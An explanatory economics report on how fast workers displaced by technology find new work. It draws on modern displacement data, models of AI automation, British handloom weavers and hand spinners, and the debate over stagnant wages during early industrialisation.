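# How fast displaced workers find new work: past episodes and the assumptions in economic models of AI

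## What adjustment speed means and how it is measured

Adjustment speed is how quickly people who lose their work to a machine, an import or a closure move to other work or stop working. Anyone who builds an economic model of advanced AI has to assume a value for it. Suppose an AI system takes over an insurance clerk's job in 2028. In many growth models, the clerk immediately starts equally productive work elsewhere, because labour moves within the period to wherever it is worth most. In some models, the clerk never moves. In a smaller group of models, a fixed fraction of the affected workers moves each year, at a rate the modellers took from past disruptions. As long as everyone eventually moves, the assumed speed has little effect on where the economy ends up but a large effect on the decades before then.

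Displacement is the loss of a worker's job or task to a machine, an import or a closure. Official statistics use a narrower definition. In *Worker Displacement* (2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts employees aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because the workplace closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished the position. This excludes a clerk who keeps her job while software takes over half her work.

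Between 2023 and 2025, about 3.3 million Americans lost a job they had held for at least three years, according to the same survey. In January 2026, 66.1 per cent of them were back in work, 18.3 per cent were unemployed and 15.7 per cent were outside the labour force. Among those who had gone from one full-time job to another, about 49 per cent earned at least as much as before. These figures are only a rough guide because they combine people who lost a job three years earlier with people who lost one the month before, and do not distinguish people re-employed in the same occupation from those who retrained.

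### Whose recovery

"Adjustment" can refer to the displaced worker's earnings, employment in the place where the job was, or national wages and output. The three recover at different speeds, and quoting one speed as if it were another causes a good deal of confusion.

*Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), a study of Chinese import competition, shows most clearly how recovery can differ between places and their workers. Employment in the exposed American areas more than recovered after 2010, but young adults and immigrants taking their first US jobs filled nearly all of the new positions. The workers who were there when the shock arrived had not fully regained their earnings by 2019, when the data end. An economist counting local jobs would therefore date the recovery to the 2010s, while one following the original workers would find it still incomplete.

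Average pay and GDP may be a poor guide to whether displaced workers have adjusted, because national figures can look healthy while those workers are still earning less. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) studies how quickly governments should let in new technology and trade. In its model, displaced workers' pay falls for a time while pay elsewhere rises, and everyone's wage is higher in the long run. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, also models a wage gap between occupations in the medium run and a single wage in the long run.

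Losses vary widely among displaced workers. Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusters and Casualties*, studied plant closures in West Germany between 2000 and 2005. They compared each displaced worker with a weighted blend of similar workers whose firms had stayed open, so they could estimate the spread of losses as well as the average. The most common loss was mild, adding up over five years to three months of the worker's old pay. Nearly a quarter of displaced workers earned more than their comparison group. The average loss was large because a minority had catastrophic losses. Education, age, gender and other recorded traits explained less than 20 per cent of the variation in losses.

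### The routes out of a disrupted job

A change of occupation is weak evidence that a displaced worker has recovered. The German workers with small losses changed occupation early, often switching industry and region as well. Those with severe losses switched about as often in the long run, but they started later and kept moving from job to job without regaining their old earnings.

Others could move to a place where employers still hire for their old occupation. But *Places versus People* found that the trade shock reduced migration both into and out of the exposed places, and that migration was still depressed in 2019. In standard models, by contrast, workers leave hard-hit areas.

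Unemployed people spend some of their time searching for work and some waiting for jobs to appear. Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers (2023), in *Unemployment and Endogenous Reallocation over the Business Cycle*, used US household surveys covering 1983 to 2014 to compare people's occupations before and after a spell without work. Even among those unemployed for nine months or more, over 40 per cent returned to their previous occupation. In the paper's model, which was fitted to these data, many unemployed people wait for prospects in their old occupation to improve, even though it currently has no jobs for them. Waiting can be sensible in a recession, but it only delays the move to another occupation if the old jobs are gone for good.

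Some displaced workers leave the labour force, and older workers do so more often. In the January 2026 survey by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 9 per cent of long-tenured displaced workers aged 25 to 54 had left, compared with 20.8 per cent of those aged 55 to 64. Each exit lowers the unemployment count even though the worker has not found a new job, so a falling unemployment rate can exaggerate how well displaced workers are adjusting.

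The remaining route is cohort replacement, in which older workers retire and new entrants choose other work. It requires no action from displaced workers. It is dependable but slow. Lehr and Restrepo set it at 2 per cent of the workforce a year, roughly the rate at which people enter and leave working life. It can restore a town's employment or eliminate an obsolete occupation without helping the people who were displaced.

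### Gross and net mobility

Workers change occupation often. Whether this suggests that a labour market could absorb a large shock quickly depends largely on which changes one counts. Gross mobility includes every change of occupation, while net mobility includes only the shift from shrinking to growing occupations.

In a hypothetical town with 1,000 clerks and 1,000 care workers, 100 clerks become care workers and 90 care workers become clerks each year. Gross mobility is 190 moves a year, or 9.5 per cent of the workforce. Net mobility, the change in the size of each occupation, is 10 people, or 0.5 per cent. If software makes 200 of the clerks' jobs redundant, the number of clerks would take 20 years to fall by 200 at the usual net pace, even though 100 clerks leave the occupation every year.

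The American data have this shape. Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers sorted jobs into 21 broad groups, such as sales or construction, and found that 44.5 per cent of people who went through unemployment came out in a different group. To measure net mobility they took the difference between arrivals and departures for each group, ignored the sign, added the differences up and halved the total, since one group's loss is another's gain. The result was 4.3 per cent of all spells. About nine in ten moves cancelled out. (Both figures are shares of completed unemployment spells, so neither is an annual rate.)

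Adjustment can be faster than past net mobility, which is low partly because past economies seldom needed more of it. If employers in the invented town stopped hiring care workers as clerks, the clerical workforce would shrink by 100 a year, and the surplus would be gone in two years even if clerks behaved just as before. But the 90 care workers who would have become clerks would stay in care work and compete with the clerks for the same jobs, so the town would have to create care jobs faster than it used to. Gross mobility shows how willing people are to move, but it is a poor guide to whether there will be enough openings for them.

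### The arithmetic of a constant rate

The simplest way to put adjustment speed into a model is a constant reallocation rate: the share of workers still in a disrupted line of work who move to another line of work each year. Call it *a*. Because the rate applies only to those who remain, the number of movers falls as the pool empties, and the share still in the old line after *t* years is

e^(−*at*).

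The half-life of adjustment is the time until half of the displaced workers have moved, or until half of a gap has closed. Setting the expression above equal to one half gives a half-life of ln 2 / *a*, or about 0.69 divided by the rate. At a rate of 3 per cent a year, the half-life is 23 years.

| Reallocation rate per year | Half-life | Still in the old line after 5 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
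| 3% | 23 years | 86% | 55% |
| 5% | 14 years | 78% | 37% |
| 10% | 7 years | 61% | 14% |
| 50% | 1.4 years | 8% | under 0.1% |

A 45-year-old who faces a moving rate of 3 per cent a year and plans to retire at 65 has a 45 per cent chance of ever moving to a new line of work. Cohort replacement, through retirement and new entry, also shrinks the old line of work. If it adds 2 per cent a year, the total rate is 5 per cent and the half-life of the old line falls to 14 years, but the 45-year-old's chance of moving is still 45 per cent.

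Workers "still in the old line" may be employed or unemployed. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, workers who have yet to move keep working in the disrupted occupation at a lower wage. Slow reallocation can lead to low pay or unemployment, depending on wage rigidity, which is how slowly wages fall to the level at which all workers attached to an occupation would be employed.

A constant rate also assumes that every worker is equally likely to move next year, however long they have been stuck. That is hard to reconcile with the German evidence that some workers adjust quickly while others suffer long-term harm. The resulting error can be large. If half of a displaced group moves at a continuous rate of 50 per cent a year and the other half at 2 per cent, 79 per cent remain after one year. An economist who fitted a single rate to that first year would predict that 10 per cent remain after ten years,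 but the true figure is 41 per cent. Short follow-ups therefore tend to make adjustment look faster than it is.

### The task model

Most models of automation treat production as a set of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. Either labour or capital (machines, software, computing power) can perform a task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Automation happens when capital becomes cheap enough to take over a task that people used to do.

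How much this raises output depends on the elasticity of substitution across tasks, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When it is below one, scarce tasks hold output back. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 but note that some published estimates are below one and others above it.

An invented economy with two equally important tasks, each done by half the workforce, shows why the speed of movement matters here. With an elasticity of 0.5, output is the harmonic mean of the two task quantities, each measured relative to its starting level:

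*Y* = 2 / (1/*x*₁ + 1/*x*₂).

If AI takes over the first task entirely and performs ten times as much of it while the displaced workers stay idle, *x*₁ is 10, *x*₂ is still 1, and output rises to 1.8 times its old level. Even an unlimited amount of the first task would only double output. If all the displaced workers move to the second task, *x*₂ becomes 2 and output reaches 3.3 times its old level. If half of them move, output reaches 2.6 times its old level, which takes 23 years at a reallocation rate of 3 per cent. In a model where workers move immediately, output reaches 3.3 times its old level in the first year.

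### Calibration

Calibration means choosing the numbers in a model so that it matches real-world measurements. Few data sets record a reallocation rate directly, so economists usually infer it from something else. They often calibrate to incidence, which is the share of the fall in an occupation's or industry's wage that its initial workers bear. If those workers could leave easily, they would escape most of the fall, so high incidence suggests slow reallocation. Lehr and Restrepo obtain their rates this way.

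Suppose that pay in an occupation falls 30 per cent behind pay in other work over 20 years, and that the workers who started in it end up 18 per cent behind on average. Incidence, the share of the relative pay fall that these workers bear, is 18/30, or 60 per cent. If workers who leave earn the going wage elsewhere straight away, only those who stayed lose out, so 60 per cent must still be in the occupation after 20 years. Solving e^(−20*a*) = 0.6 gives an exit rate, *a*, of 2.6 per cent a year.

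That inference depends heavily on the assumption about leavers. If those who left are instead still 10 per cent behind, the same average loss of 18 per cent implies that only 40 per cent stayed, and the rate becomes 4.6 per cent. So a rate fitted to earnings is better read as a measure of how fast earnings recover than of how many people change jobs.

Korinek and colleagues instead set the difficulty of moving between cognitive occupations and all others to match how often unemployed Americans who find work make that move. Their data describe people who found jobs in ordinary times, while an incidence estimate describes two decades in a declining occupation, so there is no reason to expect the two methods to agree.

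A calibrated rate also reflects the conditions of the episode it comes from. One condition is who was displaced. In the data that Korinek and colleagues use, unemployed sales and office workers take a job outside the cognitive occupations 28 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for managers and professionals. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, from Brookings, describes work by Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre in which exposed workers also differ in their savings, their age, the density of their local labour market and the transferability of their skills. Another condition is how many people were looking for work at once. Korinek and colleagues presume that changing occupations gets harder when a large part of an occupation searches together for jobs that do not yet exist. But in a variant of Lehr and Restrepo's model, workers choose how hard to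 try to leave their line of work, and they leave faster when the pay gap between it and other work is wider. A shock larger than any on record could therefore raise or lower the rate.

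## The collapse of handloom weaving in Britain

In 1820 about 240,000 people in Britain wove cotton on handlooms, mostly in their own cottages. By 1860 only about 10,000 did, because factories had moved the work to steam-powered looms. The weavers' pay collapsed well before their numbers fell.

### Boom and collapse

Mechanisation first created cotton handloom weaving as a trade and later destroyed it. Until the 1770s spinners could rarely make cotton yarn strong enough for a warp (the lengthwise threads of a cloth), so Lancashire weavers used linen for the warp and cotton for the crosswise threads. Richard Arkwright's water frame, a spinning machine, made all-cotton cloth practical. In *The labour force*, a chapter of *The Handloom Weavers* (1969), Duncan Bythell observes that cotton handloom weavers did not exist as a group before the 1770s and had effectively vanished by the late 1840s.

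Spinning factories turned out far more yarn than the existing weavers could use, and no working machine could weave it, so demand for weavers soared and their pay did too. Robert Allen's *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2017) finds that a Manchester weaver earned about 70 per cent of a building labourer's wage in 1768, but about 35 per cent more than a building labourer on average from 1793 to 1817. Allen also writes that weavers earned double or triple a labourer's pay, which may describe the peak years. Around 1800 a weaver could expect up to 23 shillings a week, according to the Open University's *Alas Poor Weavers*.

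Edmund Cartwright built the first power loom in the 1780s and spent about £30,000 on it, but never made it profitable. William Horrocks of Stockport patented the first commercially successful design in 1802, but factories adopted it slowly. Weavers' earnings began to fall after 1815 and collapsed in the 1820s, when power looms still wove a minority of British cotton cloth. One weaver told a parliamentary committee that he had earned 26 or 27 shillings a week in 1797 and 5s 6d in 1834, when he worked two more hours a day. John Maxwell, an MP, repeated this evidence in a debate (Hansard, *Hand-loom Weavers*) and added that the man's wages had once bought 281 pounds of flour and now bought 81. His money wage had fallen by 79 per cent and its value in flour by 71 per cent. Maxwell was arguing for a minimum wage and probably chose a striking case, since 27 shillings was well above what most weavers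 earned even in good years.

Allen's series for the cotton trade shows how much later the numbers fell. The last column is the average continuous rate of change since the previous date.

| Year | Hand weavers | Power looms | Share of cloth woven by power | Change in hand weavers per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 37,000 | – | – | – |
| 1792 | 95,000 | – | – | +7.9% |
| 1806 | 184,000 | hundreds | 0% | +4.7% |
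| 1812 | 208,000 | 2,400 | 1% | +2.0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% | +1.8% |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55% | −0.5% |
| 1835 | 188,000 | 108,894 | 71% | −6.3% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% | −11.4% |
| 1850 | 43,000 | 249,627 | 97% | −6.7% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100% | −14.6% |

These are estimates, since nobody took a regular census of weavers. From 1806, Allen uses figures that the statistician G. H. Wood published in 1910. For the two earliest dates, he estimated the yarn available to hand looms and divided it by an assumed amount per weaver, normally 300 pounds of yarn a year. The two methods agree well where they overlap. Figures given at the time were much looser. Maxwell spoke of 500,000 distressed hand-loom weavers in May 1834, and in the later debate he said a million people were affected. Such totals included weavers of silk, linen and wool, and perhaps weavers'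 families.

The earnings series hides a wide spread in pay, because the statisticians who compiled it usually recorded what a "good" or an "ordinary" worker earned. Allen checks the series by subtracting the cost of yarn and the manufacturer's other costs from the price of a piece of cloth, but that check assumes a good male weaver working full time. Many weavers were women, and many worked irregularly.

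Between 1820 and 1832 the number of hand weavers fell by only 5 per cent, even though the power loom's share of cotton cloth output rose from a tenth to more than half. Assuming 300 pounds of yarn per hand weaver, Allen's figures imply that total output nearly doubled. Cheap cloth attracted new buyers, and the hand weavers kept producing almost as much as before for far less money.

### Why high pay led to the power loom

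Allen's explanation starts with the hand weavers' high earnings. An inventor would pay to develop a power loom only until it could produce cloth more cheaply than hand weavers could, and when hand weavers earned more, a cruder machine could do this.

He tests this with a cost model of a 100-loom mill, built mainly on data from John Lyons's 1977 doctoral thesis on the Lancashire industry. Averaged over the working day, a good hand weaver managed about 65 picks (passes of the shuttle across the cloth) per minute, and Horrocks's loom only 35. Horrocks's loom could still compete because mills ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day and employed women at lower wages than hand weavers earned. Mills also had a new dressing machine, which stiffened the warp with flour paste before it went on the loom, so one weaver with an assistant could tend two looms.

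A 29-yard piece of standard printing cloth sold for about 300 pence between 1800 and 1817. At that price, a power loom in the model breaks even at 33 picks per minute, just below the speed Horrocks had achieved. Allen then considers what would have happened without the boom, if weavers had kept earning 70 per cent of a building labourer's wage. Cloth would have sold for 245 pence, and a power loom would have needed about 70 picks per minute to compete, a speed that engineers reached only around 1820. Allen concludes that without the high wages, which the power loom later eliminated, it might never have been invented.

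The near-match between 33 and 35 is encouraging, but it is one number from a model of one kind of cloth, and some of the costs in the model were projected back from later years. Ulster provides better support. Linen manufacturers there could have used the same looms with minor changes, but they kept to hand weaving through the 1840s because Irish labour was cheap. They began to switch only in the 1850s, after famine and emigration had pushed wages up. Even then, technical problems slowed the change, so low wages were not the only obstacle.

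### How the machine set the weaver's pay

Once mills could weave profitably, competition lowered the price of cloth towards their costs. A merchant who supplied hand weavers with yarn and sold their cloth had to match that price. He could pay the weavers at most what remained after the yarn and his own expenses.

The ceiling kept falling because the power loom kept improving while the hand loom did not. Richard Roberts's improvements of 1822 raised the power loom's average speed to about 76 picks per minute. It reached about 100 by 1836, 130 after 1842 and 200 by 1860. Allen's full-time weaver made just over two pieces a week, so each penny off the price of a piece, with yarn costs unchanged, took about two pence off weekly earnings. The fall from 300 to 245 pence between Allen's two scenarios would have reduced the weaver's earnings by nearly ten shillings a week.

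Nothing stopped pay from falling to that ceiling. W. E. Hickson, an assistant commissioner on the official inquiry into hand-loom weavers that reported around 1840, described how a weaver who could not find work at the old rate would offer to work for less, which tempted a manufacturer to make stock that nobody had ordered (quoted in William Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution*). Maxwell's minimum-wage bill would have limited the fall in pay, but the government opposed it. Wage rigidity was therefore low, and weavers who did not move suffered more from low pay than from outright unemployment.

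Another investigator, quoted by Cunningham, noted that many fabrics were still woven by hand only because hand-loom weavers earned so little. Their low pay delayed the spread of the power loom, which partly explains why the number of hand-loom weavers fell slowly. The slow fall is therefore weak evidence that weavers were reluctant to leave the trade.

Economic historians disagree about how long the delay lasted. G. N. von Tunzelmann argued in 1978 that hand weaving of cambric cloth was still competitive in the mid-1830s, and that power looms became cheaper only when better steam engines arrived in the 1840s. Lyons replied that von Tunzelmann had assumed one power loom per weaver when the usual number was two. Allen sides with Lyons. If von Tunzelmann was right, many weavers still at their looms in 1835 did not yet face a cheaper machine, and they then left the trade faster than it appears.

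### Why weavers stayed

Other work was scarce when handloom weavers most needed it. The Select Committee on Emigration, in its second report of 1827, found that the growing cotton trade had at first absorbed nearly all the workers the power loom displaced. Then a slump coincided with the spread of the machine, and most other trades were too full to take weavers in. In 1835, Maxwell told the Commons that farming already had too many workers and that trade unions were keeping weavers out of other crafts to protect their own members' wages. He was advocating a remedy, but the committee had reached much the same view eight years earlier while arguing for a different one.

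In many Lancashire villages and small towns most people wove for a living, as Bythell writes in *The problem of poverty*, so a local slump also hit the neighbours and shopkeepers who might otherwise have offered weavers work. Poor relief and charity kept weavers alive through the worst periods and made it possible to wait them out. By 1827, however, the strain on local funds was pushing some of the poorer ratepayers onto parish relief themselves.

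Many country weavers also rented a few acres, often at high rents they could afford only with their income from weaving, so leaving the trade could mean giving up the farm. The Emigration Committee thought these families had suffered most, and backed a plan to settle more than 1,200 families in North America for £75,000. The planned cost was about £62 a family, more than four years' earnings for Maxwell's weaver in 1834, and the plan covered probably about 1 per cent of handloom weavers.

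Weaving was also household work. William Radcliffe, who worked in the cotton industry, recalled in *Origin of the New System of Manufacture* (1828) that in his childhood men worked the loom while women and boys did the carding and spinning. Parents taught the trade at home, and a weaver who took a factory job gave up control of his hours. Cunningham thought hand weavers clung to this independence even when their earnings were miserable.

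Newcomers kept entering the trade, which cannot have been very hard to learn, since it took in 200,000 extra people in forty years. Allen, however, treats the high pay of the boom as a return on scarce skill. Irish weavers whose own textile industry was in decline crossed to Britain, and Cunningham reports that cotton weavers in the west of Scotland felt their competition severely. These arrivals helped keep the number of weavers up and piece rates down, even if established weavers were leaving.

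### Who left

Age seems to have mattered most. Hickson believed that young men were either earning better wages or abandoning the trade. He most pitied the old, whom he expected to remain weavers until they died. They had stayed "in hope of better times" until their sight and strength failed, and their children had married and moved away, leaving nobody to help at the loom.

Some adults did move to new work, and it helped to be in a factory already. Many spinning mills had added sheds of hand looms, and Cunningham found that the weavers in them had little to complain of. In the West of England wool trade, employers apparently absorbed these weavers as power looms came in. The distress was concentrated among people who wove at home, who had to change their workplace, hours and often town as well as their machine.

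Hickson's testimony is an observer's impression, but research on a later trade with much better records found the same pattern. Hillary Vipond used more than 170 million individual census records from 1851 to 1911 to study English bootmaking as it mechanised. In the abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in 2026, she reports that 152,000 artisanal jobs disappeared and 144,000 new ones emerged. Established bootmakers rarely lost their jobs, and the old craft shrank because young men stopped entering it. Vipond's thesis, *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2024), attributes this to the pace of adoption, because when machines spread slowly, some demand for the old skill survives, and established workers can meet it while the young look elsewhere.

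Cotton weavers were less fortunate than that suggests. The older ones often kept their occupation, but their pay fell by far more than half.

### How fast the trade shrank

The employment series gives a rough annual rate of decline. Between 1820 and 1850 the number of hand weavers fell from 240,000 to 43,000, so the average continuous rate was

ln(240/43) / 30 = 1.72 / 30 = 5.7 per cent a year,

which means a half-life of 12 years. Starting in 1832, when the fall began in earnest, raises the rate to 9.2 per cent. For the decade from 1835 to 1845 it is 11.4 per cent, with a half-life of six years.

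The timing of the decline within that decade is doubtful. Hickson was surprised to hear "from universal testimony" that there were almost as many cotton hand looms in use as ever. This is hard to reconcile with the series, which shows that the trade had shrunk by a fifth by 1835. If most of the fall came after his visits, the decline was later and steeper than the table suggests.

None of these figures is a reallocation rate. New entrants offset exits in the count, so weavers could have left faster than the trade shrank. Deaths and retirements shrink the trade without anyone changing jobs, so the reallocation rate could also be lower than the rate of decline. Part-time work adds another problem, because a farmer who wove only in winter might disappear from the series without changing his main occupation.

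Hansard records that visitors to weaving families in Manchester in 1837 found 876 families living on the income of 1,740 looms, or about two looms per family. If the younger members of every family had moved to other work and the family had kept one loom working, the number of weavers would have halved without any head of household leaving the trade.

This makes a large difference for 1835–45. If nobody entered weaving, 2 per cent of weavers a year died or retired (the turnover rate that Lehr and Restrepo use), and everyone else was equally likely to leave, then 9.4 per cent a year must have moved to other work. If instead each family gave up its second loom, the total would fall from 188,000 to 94,000, and deaths and retirements would reduce it to 77,000 by 1845. Only 2.5 per cent of the remaining weavers a year would then have had to change trade to bring the total down to the recorded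 60,000.

The same ten years of data therefore fit an exit rate of between 2.5 and 9.4 per cent a year among established weavers, or a half-life between 7 and 28 years. The Manchester ratio may not hold for the whole country, and older weavers probably died faster than 2 per cent a year. But Hickson's account, in which children left and their parents were stranded, suggests a rate towards the lower end. Using 11.4 per cent as the rate at which displaced adults find other work would very likely be too optimistic.

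### Hand spinning

The spinning machines that made the weavers prosperous had already displaced a much larger group, the hand spinners. Benjamin Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that hand spinning employed about 700,000 people in Britain around 1770, or 8 per cent of the population. Nearly all were women and children. The machines raised output per worker more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830.

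No unemployment statistics exist for the period, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources, mainly surveys of the work available in particular places. Around 1770 the writer Arthur Young found that work for women was widely available, and he reported spinning in more than half of the places he described. In 1834 a royal commission on poor relief asked parishes about women's work and received 1,563 replies. Women had little or irregular work in 34 per cent of these parishes and none in 14 per cent.

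Schneider also compared the places that appear in both surveys. Young found work for women in all of them, and it was scarce or irregular in only one. By 1834, half had only little or irregular work for women. Spinning had been present in more than 40 per cent of these places but had disappeared from all of them.

Schneider matched the places in the two surveys, so the differences between them do not arise from covering different parts of the country. Matching does not separate the effect of the machines from that of other changes in rural England over those sixty years, although respondents in several parishes blamed the loss of spinning without being asked. Because the sources describe parishes and do not follow individuals, Schneider cannot say how many women were out of work or give a reallocation rate.

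Schneider's 2023 working paper finds that the effects on households began in the 1780s and lasted until at least the mid-1830s. Factories offered few replacement jobs. In 1851, jobs directly created by the new technology employed less than 1 per cent of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

Fifty years is longer than most working lives, so many of the women short of work in 1834 had grown up after the spinning jobs had gone and had never lost one. Cohort replacement could shrink hand weaving because many weavers' children found other work. But in villages with no factory and little winter farm work, the next generation of women was underemployed too.

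## British wages in early industrialisation

Handloom weavers made up only about 4 per cent of Britain's workforce at their peak, so their falling wages could have had little effect on the national average. Yet average wages also seem to have lagged behind output. Between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by more than a third, while the average real wage (pay adjusted for the cost of living) may have risen by as little as an eighth. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named this lag after Friedrich Engels, who in 1845 described industrialists growing rich on the misery of their workers. The lag ended around the middle of the nineteenth century. From 1840 to 1900 output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

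Economists who worry about AI often cite the pause in British wage growth during early industrialisation as a precedent. Historians still dispute how large the pause was, and those who accept that it happened disagree about its cause.

### Four wage series

Charles Feinstein's *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998), the most widely accepted source, divides the estimated average earnings of manual workers by the price of what working families bought. Allen kept Feinstein's money earnings but revised the price index. Gregory Clark built a separate series of wages and prices in *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (2005) and revised it in 2010. *Unreal wages?* (2018), by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, uses the pay of workers hired by the year. Nicholas Crafts's *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020) reports what each series implies for 1780 to 1840.

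| Series | Whose pay | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | Manual workers | 12% | 0.2% |
| Allen | Manual workers, revised prices | 18% | 0.3% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | Men on annual contracts | 35% | 0.5% |
| Clark | Day wages across the economy | 46.5% | 0.6% |
| *Output per worker, for comparison* | | *38–39%* | *0.5%* |

Allen's paper compared Feinstein's estimate of a 12 per cent rise in wages with a 46 per cent rise in output per worker. Crafts showed that Allen's sources for output imply a rise of 39 per cent, and that Allen's own wage series rose by 18 per cent. These corrections shrink the gap from 34 percentage points to 21. The gap nearly disappears on Humphries and Weisdorf's figures, and Clark's figures show wages growing faster than output per worker.

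### Prices, days and workers

Most of the difference between Clark's estimates and the pessimists' comes from prices. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) notes that Feinstein's and Clark's money wages are very similar, and that Feinstein, Allen and Clark all find that real wages stagnated before 1815. Between 1815 and 1851, real wages rose by 21 per cent on Feinstein's figures, 25 per cent on Allen's and 51 per cent on Clark's. If money wages were the same, Clark's estimate of the cost of living must have ended up about 17 per cent lower than Allen's.

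Much of this disagreement is about bread. In 2005 Clark estimated that bread made up 18.5 per cent of the family budget, a figure lowered by his use of a political pamphlet from 1734. Feinstein and Allen put bread and flour at nearly 30 per cent. Clark later adopted a share close to theirs but still inferred the price of bread from the price of wheat. Retail bread was cheap relative to wheat in the 1770s and 1780s, and Clark took this to mean that its quality had fallen. Allen replied that the law fixed the quality of the loaf in these price records, and that cheaper milling, competition and a 1757 reform of price-setting could explain the low prices. Clark offered no direct evidence that bread got worse, so the lower wage estimates look better founded on this point. Allen did, however, adopt Clark's data on rents.

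To convert day wages into yearly income, historians also need to know how many days people worked. Humphries and Weisdorf avoided guessing by using annual contracts. They concluded that earlier series understate incomes during the industrial revolution, because people worked more days than historians had assumed. At the same daily wage, a labourer who works 300 days a year instead of 250 earns a fifth more. He also produces more, so annual output should be compared with annual earnings, but he has fifty fewer days off. Allen made no allowance for a longer working year, and acknowledges that some of the measured growth in productivity may be due to extra work.

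The wages in this series come from men's annual contracts. If a labourer's wife lost her income from hand spinning, as hundreds of thousands of women did, the household could have become poorer while his pay rose.

Estimates of men's wage growth also depend on which workers are counted. Crafts and Mills (2020) report in *The Race Between Population and Technology* that London builders' day wages had no upward trend between 1570 and 1850, but that workers in the North of England made significant gains. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023) built a national measure from farm wages, adjusted for changes in county populations. Acemoglu and Johnson report that this measure rose by 8 per cent between 1770 and 1833 using Allen's prices and 13 per cent using Clark's. Over the same years, Feinstein's economy-wide series rose by 21 per cent and Clark's by 40 per cent. Cotton factory workers' weekly pay rose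 from 121 pence in 1806 to 124 pence in 1820, but average pay across the cotton industry fell from 200 pence to 108 because handloom earnings collapsed.

Real wages probably grew slowly until the 1830s, and more slowly than output per worker. The gap was probably smaller than in the well-known comparison, in which real wages grew 12 per cent and output per worker 46 per cent.

### Allen's explanation: scarce capital

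Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital, meaning machines, buildings, housing and infrastructure. His model has one national economy and one wage. Output (*Y*) depends on capital (*K*), land (*T*) and the number of workers (*L*) multiplied by an index of their productivity (*A*):

*Y* = *f*(*AL*, *K*, *T*).

A rise in *A* has the same effect on output as an increase in the number of workers. Each year the capital stock gains new investment (*I*) and loses 2.4 per cent to depreciation:

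*K*ₜ = *K*ₜ₋₁ + *I*ₜ − 0.024 *K*ₜ₋₁.

Household budgets from the period indicate that workers, on average, saved nothing. In the model capitalists therefore save 19.6 per cent of profits, landowners save 13.8 per cent of rents, and together they pay for all investment:

*I* = 0.196 × profits + 0.138 × rents.

The wage is labour's share of output divided by the number of workers.

Wages stall in this model because capital and labour are poor substitutes. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between them at about 0.2 in 1810, so if wages rose by 10 per cent relative to the cost of capital, employers would use only 2 per cent more capital per worker. Outside a few mechanised industries, employers had little choice of technique, and every new job in a growing town required housing and infrastructure. When productivity rises faster than capital under these conditions, capital becomes the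 scarce input and its owners take most of the gain.

A simplified version without land shows how strong the effect is. Wage growth is then

*g*(wage) = *g*(*A*) − (capital's share / elasticity) × [*g*(*A*) − *g*(capital per worker)],

where *g* stands for annual growth. Allen's growth accounts use a capital share of 0.35. Dividing that by 0.2 gives 1.75, so each percentage point by which capital per worker lags behind productivity takes 1.75 points off wage growth. From 1800 to 1830 *A* grew by 1.3 per cent a year and capital per worker by 0.37 per cent. The formula gives a wage fall of 0.3 per cent a year, and in Allen's data wages were flat. From 1830 to 1860 the two growth rates were 1.4 and 1.06 per cent. The formula gives wage growth of 0.8 per cent a year, and the data show 0.86. (It predicts too little growth after 1860. Allen's full model, in which the elasticity can change, does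 better.)

Capital eventually caught up because higher profits paid for more investment. Crafts's figures imply a capital stock worth about 1.75 years of output. If profits and rents each take 20 per cent of national income, roughly as Allen estimates for the 1770s, investment is 6.7 per cent of output and the capital stock grows by 1.4 per cent a year. But between 1800 and 1830 the number of workers and their productivity each grew by about 1.3 per cent a year, or 2.6 per cent together, so capital fell behind. With profits at 40 per cent and rents at 12 per cent, close to Allen's estimates for 1840, investment is 9.5 per cent of output and capital grows by 3 per cent a year, fast enough to start closing the gap.

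Allen chose the model's productivity growth to match recorded output and fitted the income shares for 1770 and 1860, so the model's match to those figures is weak evidence for it. The timing of the wage stall and recovery is a better test because Allen did not impose it, and the model reproduces it well. When Allen refitted the model to Clark's wages, it worked almost as well, with a milder stall.

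### Wages in bread and wages in cloth

The income shares that Allen fitted are the weak point of his model. In the model, labour's share of income falls from 68 per cent in 1770 to 58 per cent in 1860, and the low elasticity of substitution depends on those figures. But Crafts argues that labour's share hardly changed.

Crafts objects to the prices Allen used in 2009. Dividing workers' pay by the price of what they bought, largely food and housing, shows whether they lived better. Measuring whether they received a smaller share of output requires dividing their pay by the price of what the economy produced, which included cotton cloth that was getting cheaper every year. Crafts calls this second measure the product wage. Labour's share of national income equals the product wage divided by output per worker. Allen did not have the output price index needed to calculate the product wage, so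 he used consumer prices.

| Year | Output per worker (1770 = 100) | Pay in consumer prices | Product wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 104 | 105 | 97 | 57% |
| 1800 | 114 | 109 | 104 | 56% |
| 1820 | 116 | 112 | 112 | 59% |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 | 140 | 59% |
| 1860 | 164 | 155 | 167 | 60% |

From 1780 to 1840 the product wage, which measures pay against the price of what workers produce, rose by 44 per cent, slightly more than output per worker. Employers paid workers a steady share of the value of what they sold, but those goods were losing value relative to the things workers needed. Between 1801 and 1840 the price of British exports fell by 44 per cent relative to imports, so foreign customers received part of the benefit of the new machines.

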